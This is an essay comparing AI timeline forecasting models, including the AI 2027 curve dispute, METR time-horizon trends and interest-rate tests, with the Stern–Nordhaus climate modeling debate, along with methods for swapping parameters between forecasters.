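In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) argued that the curve's assumed shape determined the arrival date and that the data had little effect. A Reddit user had already tested this by lowering the starting horizon in the project's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most common arrival date was still the middle of 2026, but the median moved to 2035 because about half of the simulations did not use the accelerating curve. The objection is therefore decisive against that curve but only partly undermines the forecast as a whole.

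METR's data consisted of 11 points. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and could hardly tell the fits apart. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months, much as damage functions that agreed at 2 °C had diverged at 6 °C. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend by arguing that certain data points should count more than others:

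| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% faster | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*, Jurkovic's central values | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady growth at the fast pace of 2024–2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Steady growth at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

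In 2026 the project still placed a similar milestone in the future, which counts against the first two curves. The other curves remain possible, and choosing between them matters more than choosing the threshold.

titotal also found problems that a reader could not have discovered by changing the parameters. The model assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research. Run backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup was 3 to 30 percent. The project's preferred second method appeared to start from a curve fitted to scores on a test of AI research skills, but the code never used that curve. The forecasters had entered their own dates for when AI would master the test. Lifland replied that the fit had informed those dates, and agreed that the write-up should have made this clear.

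### The reply

The project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The implied speedup since 2022 came largely from a bug, and fixing it made the median nine months later. After all corrections, including those from another critic, the median with Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent. The *Response* calls this normal for a young field. It also argues that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, such as whether to go to law school, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone.

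The project team continued to defend the accelerating curve, and Lifland now thought it deserved more than the 45 percent weight he had originally given it. One of his arguments was that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which doubling at a steady rate would never reach. Another was that very long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 years should be easier than going from one minute to two.

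titotal had disputed earlier versions of both arguments. AI learns from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. The original forecast had itself conceded that the horizon might never become infinite, since even a very good AI may fail more often as tasks get longer. Lifland's first argument, if it is right, shows that growth has to accelerate at some point. It does not show that the acceleration had begun by 2025 or that each doubling takes 10 percent less time, and the date depends on both. In his first reply, in the comments under the critique, Lifland had called the choice of function "fairly arbitrary".

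Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thought in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that much of the dispute was about how closely a model has to match past data, and that titotal sometimes asked for too much. *The practical value of flawed models* reports that its author had found the accelerating curve suspicious before the critique appeared and had set the curve's probability to about zero in the public code. Lifland estimated that anyone who did this and accepted the rest of the model would still get a more than 10 percent chance by the end of 2027.

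### The 2026 versions

The project replaced the model at the end of 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) has three stages. AI first automates coding, then automates the judgment needed to choose good research projects, and finally improves itself rapidly. The first milestone is now the "automated coder", and the model uses time horizons to estimate how much effective compute reaching it requires.

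Readers can now change the shape of the curve, which still has a very large effect on the forecast. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the project's model. One of them controls whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last, and changing it alone can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

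METR's note presents a simpler alternative to the larger model, with eight parameters and no time horizons. In this model, AI does 99 percent of AI research and development by about 2032. The two largest uncertainties are how to measure progress in algorithms and how much real work a given amount of effective compute can automate. METR concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. The agreement between the two models gives some support to the central date, but both assume that effective compute drives automation, so their agreement cannot test that assumption.

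Lifland and Kokotajlo publish separate forecasts from the same model, each using his own settings. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved to mid-2028 and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). Both shifts were about as large as the two-year gap that remained between the medians. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly earlier dates again and somewhat more confidence in them.

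People who open the model first see a single forecast, based on its default settings. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* in response to news articles that had misread the changes to their forecasts. To reduce the confusion, the website now starts with Kokotajlo's settings instead of Lifland's.

Other forecasters have started to place themselves on the same scale. One commenter on the project's first-quarter update described his views as between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After checking his numbers, he decided that they were close to Lifland's, though he had an earlier date for the automated coder and a later one for AI that outperforms top experts. Another reader then asked for his median value for every adjustable parameter.

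### What interest rates say about AI

GATE does not include market prices. Its authors regret this because prices reflect expectations, so people could use them to test a model years before the events it predicts. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed such a test in a 2023 essay, which they later developed into the paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*.

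Their argument uses the Ramsey rule in the opposite direction from Stern. They started with the interest rate, after inflation, and asked what growth investors must expect. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. With ρ = 1 percent and η = 1, raising expected growth from 2 to 10 percent a year gives

r = 1% + 1 × 2% = 3%
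r = 1% + 1 × 10% = 11%

Fear of extinction should also raise interest rates. People who may not live to spend their savings save less, and a 2 percent yearly risk of extinction adds 2 percentage points to r, just as it would under Stern's interpretation of ρ. Low long-term rates are therefore evidence against both wonderful and disastrous AI in the near future. In early 2023, 30-year inflation-protected U.S. government bonds paid roughly 1.5 percent, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets did not expect either outcome within 30 years.

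The test is much weaker against someone who thinks explosive growth is merely possible. Suppose that growth is 2 percent for ten years, and that there is some chance it then jumps to 10 percent for the following twenty. Investors value a bond by averaging its present value over the possible futures, as Weitzman did with uncertain discount rates, and the low-growth futures dominate the average:

| Chance of 10% growth after ten years | Yearly return on a 30-year bond |
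|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

A 20 percent chance of explosive growth adds only 0.6 percentage points to long-term rates. Even if that growth were infinite, the same chance would add no more than about 0.74 points. Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy can easily move rates by that much.

Looking at changes in rates instead of their level avoids some of this difficulty. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined American bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. If each release had made investors expect faster growth, yields should have risen. Instead, they fell on average, mostly on long-term bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model of saving, this means investors lowered their forecasts of consumption growth or came to think that extreme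 outcomes, either extinction or great abundance, were less likely.

Yields can fall without investors doubting AI's abilities. A release moves prices only to the extent that it surprises investors, so an impressive model can still lower yields if they expected a better one. There are also few major releases, and other economic news arrives in the weeks after each one.

The Ramsey rule may also fail here, because it describes a single typical person whose consumption grows with the economy. If AI makes the owners of chips and companies rich while wages fall, workers who expect this have good reason to save more now, which pushes interest rates down. Uncertainty about who will gain has the same effect. Investors who expect explosive growth may be too few, or have too little money, to move the government bond market, and betting against those bonds pays off only once other investors change their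 minds.

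## Which lessons carry over from climate models to AI timelines

AI forecasters can now put each other's assumptions into one model, as Nordhaus did with Stern's, and change one number at a time to see how far the predicted date moves. The climate dispute is a useful guide only where climate-economy models and AI timeline models are alike.

Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasting with early climate projection and with pandemic modeling. In all three, the stakes are high, researchers understand the underlying process poorly, and the events are too rare to show whose forecasts are reliable. *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, a blog post, describes climate as a problem with too many possible futures to work through by intuition. But its author would trust a talented forecaster's intuition over a model for a question such as how many countries will have nuclear weapons in 2105, because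 a proper model would have to cover most of the world and one error could spoil it. Neither work discusses Stern and Nordhaus, so applying the lessons of their dispute to AI timelines is an inference.

### What the two kinds of model have in common

Writing a forecast as equations reveals differences that ordinary words hide. METR's best-known trend tracks the length of tasks that AI completes half the time, while the forecast behind *AI 2027* used the length it completes 80 percent of the time. Two people could agree that AI can do "an hour of work" but have quite different abilities in mind, and they would find out when they had to enter a number in a shared model.

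Both kinds of model also go far beyond their data. Nordhaus fitted his damage function to estimates for a few degrees of warming and then used it for much hotter worlds. Timeline models extend METR's trend to tasks that would take people months or years. In its January update, METR (2026) had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. The trend also depended somewhat on which tasks METR included.

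Small groups built most of the influential timeline models, as Stern's team and Nordhaus did theirs. Sarma and colleagues found that independent researchers had not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. Outsiders can run several of the timeline models, however, which gives their modelers an advantage over Stern's team. A Reddit user with the code for *AI 2027* could test its curve in a way that Nordhaus could not test PAGE.

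### Facts, values and missing theory

Stern and Nordhaus disagreed partly about what people owe to later generations, and no measurement can settle that. Most parameters in a timeline model are factual, such as how fast spending on chips will grow. In *GATE*, even pure time preference describes how investors behave, at least when the aim is to predict a date. So if swapping parameter values traces a timeline disagreement to one parameter, the two sides should also learn what to measure.

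Sarma and colleagues suggest measuring whether training runs that cost $10 billion or more produce systems that can handle new kinds of tasks. They also suggest measuring the share of AI research that AI carries out, though the companies keep the best data on this private. Climate economics suggests that agreement may not come quickly, because economists have moved closer to agreement on the discount rate than on climate damage, even though damage is a question of fact.

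Values matter for AI policy too, but they usually enter after the forecast is made. In DICE, the planner's ρ and η help to set the carbon price, so the output is a recommendation, whereas most timeline models give only a date. A government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same date may still weigh security against innovation differently. Forecasters can keep ethics out of most of their swaps, but agreement on a date will resolve less of the policy dispute than agreement on a carbon price would have.

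Climate models also have firmer foundations, because their temperature equations follow from the conservation of energy and scientists can check them against measurements. Nobody has a comparable theory of how much computation it takes to automate a job. Sarma and colleagues think the field may still lack shared standards for what counts as evidence.

The central disagreement they identify is whether current methods will reach AGI with more computation and data, or whether AGI requires something new. The AI researcher Yann LeCun holds that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they have no model of the world and cannot plan. Someone who agrees with him has no sensible number to enter for the computation that current methods would need to reach AGI. They reject the equation itself, so changing its parameters cannot represent their view. Parameter swaps work best when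 both sides accept the same model structure, which may not be true of the widest disagreements about AI.

### A date that events will check

Nobody will ever observe a social cost of carbon, because even in 2200 nobody could separate the harm done by one ton from the harm done by the rest. A timeline model forecasts the date of an event, so people can check whether the event has happened by then. Forecasters can also learn along the way, and the AI Futures Project tentatively plans to revise its forecasts every quarter. These chances to test and revise forecasts are the best reason to expect AI forecasters to settle their differences sooner than the climate economists did.

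But some milestones are hard to observe. The date of the project's automated coder milestone depends on whether an AI company would rather give up its human engineers or its AI. No company has to make that choice, so people could argue for years about when the milestone was reached.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's Law, the observation that chips improve at a steady rate, became a target that the industry planned around, and Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. If a forecast of early AGI attracts money and talent and then comes true, its accuracy is only partly evidence for the model behind it.

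A more serious problem is that the later shape of a growth curve may stay untested until the forecast no longer matters. Suppose AI can now complete tasks that take a person 16 hours, and the next doubling of this time horizon takes four months. If every doubling takes four months, the horizon will be 128 hours a year from now. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, it will be about 167 hours.

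A single measurement could not distinguish the two curves. The top of METR's confidence interval for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, even after the update narrowed the interval. The curves take about 18 months to differ by that much. Less than three months later, the accelerating curve reaches 2,000 hours, a year of full-time work. Measuring several AI systems would reduce the error, but not the part that comes from the choice of tasks, which all the measurements share. A student choosing a degree or a legislature drafting a law would have to act before the data clearly favored one curve.

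### Two invented forecasters

A small example with invented numbers illustrates what a swap can and cannot tell people who disagree about a date. Forecasters A and B agree that AI can now complete 16-hour tasks. A thinks that AI can replace software engineers once it completes 2,000-hour tasks, and that its time horizon doubles every 4 months. B thinks it must complete 32,000-hour tasks, and that each doubling takes 8 months. With steady doubling, the wait is

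months = doubling time × log₂(target / 16)

which gives 4 × log₂(125) = 27.9 months for A and 8 × log₂(2,000) = 87.7 months for B.

If A uses B's doubling time but keeps its own target, A's wait rises to 55.7 months, which closes 47 percent of the gap. If B uses A's doubling time instead, B's wait falls to 43.9 months, which closes 73 percent. The share of the gap explained by the doubling time depends on which forecast is changed, because B's target is about eleven doublings away and A's is only seven, so the same change in doubling time changes B's wait more.

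Now suppose A and B keep their numbers but use a different curve. In the table, their doubling times apply only to the first doubling, except in the top row.

| Later doublings | A's wait | B's wait | Gap closed by swapping the doubling time (A's side, B's side) | Gap closed by swapping the target (A's side, B's side) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same length | 27.9 months | 87.7 months | 47%, 73% | 27%, 53% |
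| Each 10% shorter | 20.8 months | 54.8 months | 61%, 81% | 19%, 39% |
| Each 20% longer | 51.2 months | 255.4 months | 25%, 63% | 37%, 75% |

When later doublings get shorter, a distant target adds little time, so the target looks unimportant. When they get longer, most of the wait comes at the end, and the target explains more of the gap between A's and B's forecasts than the doubling time does, whichever forecast we start from. The main source of disagreement can therefore change with the assumption about later doublings, even though neither A nor B has changed their mind about any parameter the model lists.

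The curve also moves B's forecast from 54.8 to 255.4 months, a wider range than the original gap between the two forecasts. But if A and B took the curve from the same public model, neither has a reason to mention it. Similarly, discounting looked more important than it should have in DICE-2016 because the model's climate warmed too slowly whichever discount rate the user chose.

### What organized comparisons have found

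Energy modelers have worked on this kind of problem for fifty years. The Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University began in 1976, when many people who studied energy policy thought officials were getting too many precise-looking projections and too little understanding. *Modeling for insights, not numbers* (Huntington, Weyant and Sweeney, 1982) describes the forum's early work.

The forum brings officials and modelers together to choose a question, run several models on the same scenarios and find out why the results differ. Its first study examined how much restrictions on energy would reduce long-run economic output. A simple curve showed how much the answer depended on whether firms could replace energy with other inputs. According to *Model Evaluation for Policy Insights* (Huntington, 2021), some government analysts who took part in the early studies changed the figure they used for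 how energy demand responds to prices. Studies that tried to predict energy markets were less successful because their results depended too much on uncertain assumptions.

Joseph DeCarolis gave similar advice to readers of long-term energy projections when he headed the US Energy Information Administration: "Whatever you do, don't start believing the numbers" (quoted in Hennick 2025, *The role of modeling in the energy transition*). This advice is harder to follow with a timeline model, because most of its readers want the predicted date. The forum's record suggests that comparing timeline models would do more to explain why their dates differ than to find the right date.

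In another comparison, *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues (2018) examined whether uncertain parameters or model structure matter more. They had six modeling teams run 125 combinations of population growth, productivity growth and climate sensitivity, using five values of each. They then fitted a simple formula to each model's results and fed it a million random draws.

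Even setting up the runs was difficult. The six models represented technical progress so differently that they shared no single productivity parameter, so Gillingham and colleagues had to ask each team to adjust its own version until output per person grew by the agreed amount. Every model had a climate sensitivity parameter, but the teams changed other climate parameters along with it in different ways, so a parameter with the same name may not have the same effect in two models.

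They concluded that the three parameters generally mattered more than the differences between models. The standard deviation of the models' averages was 26 percent of the total standard deviation for the temperature in 2100 and 80 percent for the social cost of carbon, which is about 7 and 64 percent of the variance. The median cost of a ton was $18 in DICE, $15 in WITCH, which has a similar damage function, and $2 in FUND, which has a different one. The other three models did not include climate damage, so the study could not vary it across all six.

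The general conclusion therefore does not hold for the quantity that Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about. It also depends on which parameters the study varied and how widely. The range for productivity growth, which had by far the largest influence, came from a survey that 13 economists completed.

With the teams' usual settings, all six models put warming in 2100 between 3.75 and 4.25 °C. Gillingham and colleagues suspected that revisions after earlier comparisons had made the models' results more alike. The agreement disappeared when the parameters changed. Raising climate sensitivity by 1 °C added about 0.4 °C to the temperature in 2100 in some models and almost 1 °C in others. AI forecasters who find that two models give the same median date should therefore change a parameter in both and compare the results before they treat the agreement as evidence.

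### Swapping assumptions more carefully

A and B could learn more from a swap if they first sorted their parameters into facts, values and definitions. They may mean different things by "replacing software engineers", in which case their different targets are not a disagreement. If both forecast when AI will be able to do 2,000-hour tasks, A's wait is 27.9 months and B's is 55.7, and the only remaining dispute is over the doubling time. They may also disagree about the sorting, because one person can treat a parameter as a fact while another treats it as a value. Nordhaus inferred ρ from market returns, while Stern chose it on ethical grounds. Labeling each person's reason for a number works better than labeling the number itself, and doesn't require them to agree on a label.

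They should then run every swap from both sides, as the French group did with its eight runs. This is impractical in a large model. The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters by METR's count, so two people who disagreed about all of them would have more than eight billion combinations to run. They can instead group the parameters into three or four broad beliefs and swap each group as a whole.

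Grouping also helps with a deeper objection to swaps, that people choose some numbers to fit together. Nordhaus picked ρ and η jointly to match the return on capital, so changing only one produces an economy that nobody considers realistic. A doubling time and a curve fitted to the same METR data are linked in the same way.

Any difference that the swap leaves unexplained should appear next to the main result, not in a footnote, where Nordhaus put his factor of two. A small residual can also be misleading. Nordhaus's published price came within 3 percent of Stern's partly because he had revised other parts of DICE. If A and B swap every setting in one model, the residual is necessarily zero.

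A more informative residual is the gap between the date the model gives with B's settings and the date B would give without the model. If the model gives 2034 and B believes 2040, the six-year difference comes from something the model leaves out. Many of the economists in the 2014 survey had a similar gap, since they recommended lower discount rates than their own ρ and η implied.

The answer can also depend on which output they compare. Suppose a government wants to know only whether AI will reach the target within three years. A's answer is yes and B's is no. With steady doubling, B's answer changes to yes only if B adopts both A's doubling time and A's target. On the accelerating curve, adopting A's doubling time is enough. Testing many outputs gives people more chances to pick the one that suits their case. They can guard against this by choosing the outputs before the first run, based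 on the decision they have to make.

The step most clearly missing from Nordhaus's swap was changing the model's functional forms, which is also the hardest step to do fairly. People can discuss the range of a parameter, but there is no natural list of curves to choose from, and a determined modeler can find one that produces almost any date. A and B could limit themselves to curves that fit past data and that at least one of them would defend.

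Backcasting, the energy modelers' term for running a model over past years with the actual inputs, can rule out some model forms. Huntington used it to find out why forecasts of oil prices in the 1980s had gone wrong. They failed partly because demand responded less to falling prices after 1982 than it had to rising prices in the 1970s, and a model with one fixed price response could not reproduce that difference. But modelers can adjust a model until it matches the past, and backcasting cannot distinguish between curves that have not yet diverged.

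Independently built models provide a further check because they may not share the same hidden assumptions, but few timeline models are fully independent, and several reuse Cotra's or Davidson's estimates. Models that are more independent may also disagree. In Epoch AI's review of earlier work, models based on how AI develops, including Cotra's with its median of 2052, gave shorter timelines than outside-view models, which treat AI more like other technologies and research goals. Someone still has to judge which kind of reasoning deserves more weight.

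Modelers can find out why such models differ by giving them the same inputs where possible, as Calel and Stainforth did when they separated physical from economic assumptions. Huntington points out that standard inputs make differences easier to explain but hide the uncertainty about the inputs themselves, so a comparison also needs some runs with each team's own settings. He would also prefer that the leader of the comparison not own any of the models. In AI forecasting, the people who built the models have often run the comparisons themselves.

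Speed is the main practical obstacle. Gillingham and colleagues began their survey of economists in the summer of 2014 and published in 2018. On A's forecast, AI would go from 16-hour to 2,000-hour tasks in little more than half that time. The AI Futures Project replaced its first model within a year.

A much smaller exercise could still be useful. Huntington proposes that modelers report every climate-policy model's results for one standard carbon tax, so that readers can quickly see how strongly each model responds to the tax. Timeline modelers could report when their models reach an agreed milestone, assuming first that computing power grows at an agreed rate and then that it grows half as fast. If two models gave the same first date but very different second dates, readers would learn that the models differ in how sensitive they are to growth in computing power, which the headline forecasts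 don't show.
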